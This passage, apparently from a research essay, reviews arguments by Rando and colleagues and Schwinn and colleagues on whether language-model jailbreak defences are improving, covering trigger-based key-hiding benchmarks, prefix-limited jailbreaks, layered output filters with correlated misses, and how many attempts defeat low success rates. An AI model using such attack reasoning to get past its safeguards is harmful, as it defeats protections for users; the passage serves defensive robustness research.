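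Another suggestion is to train a model to hide a key unless the input contains a secret trigger. An attack succeeds if it makes the model reveal the key. Researchers would know in advance that at least one successful input exists, so if an attack failed, they would know it was too weak. With image benchmarks such as AttackBench, researchers usually don't know in advance whether a successful input exists.

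They also recommend public leaderboards, more research on open models, and research access to proprietary models that stay unchanged for a guaranteed period. Rando and colleagues similarly recommend formal sub-problems for work aimed at scientific understanding. One example would be jailbreaks that may add only a fixed-length prefix. Erase-and-check already solves a problem of this type for a given filter, which suggests that such restrictions can make proofs possible.

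The main objection to studying small problems is that success on them may not carry over to real systems. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that image classifiers that did well against small perturbations failed when colours or weather changed, and that people have defeated language models with simple rewordings that automated attacks missed. Rapid progress in model capabilities could also make the results obsolete. These are good reasons to study real systems as well, but small problems are still useful because a defence that fails on one is unlikely to withstand an attacker with more freedom.

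### Average-case and worst-case progress

Rando and colleagues consider several objections to their position. One is that unbounded attackers are the real problem and researchers have moved on from a simplified version of it. This is a good reason to study jailbreaks, but it does not provide a way to measure progress against them. Another is that preventing jailbreaks should be easier than classifying images correctly, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. But harmful information can take many forms, and an attacker may be able to assemble it from model responses that each look harmless.

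A third reply is that layered safeguards may reduce risk enough without a guarantee. Language models offer an opportunity that image classifiers did not, because a filter can examine the meaning of the output as well as the input. Schwinn and colleagues note that such filters have had strong results in tests. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks independently, only 0.1% get past all three. But if all three miss the same attacks, 10% get through, and a determined attacker will look for those. Rando and colleagues add that complex systems whose details are kept secret are harder for outsiders to test, so flaws may remain hidden.

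The last reply is that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be generally true but regard it as average-case progress. Suppose a developer reduces the success rate of a typical jailbreak attempt from 1% to 0.01%, and that attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts falls from 63% to 1%, but an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts at the lower rate has a 63% chance.

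This would be a real improvement for most purposes, especially if the developer can detect repeated attempts and block the account. It would matter less where a single success could do great damage, or where attackers can run the model on their own computers without limits. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) offers guarantees for random changes to a prompt that preserve its meaning. These guarantees are useful for ordinary users, who word the same question in different ways, but they don't cover attackers, who choose their wording deliberately.

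Rando and colleagues conclude that worst-case security has barely improved, since most models still produce harmful output under attack. A successful jailbreak proves that a model is not fully secure, but it does not show how much harder the model has become to break. The evidence therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the claim in their full title that the field "Is Not Making Any Progress". A better test would be to attack fixed versions of older and newer models with the same adaptive methods and budget, and record how much effort each success required.
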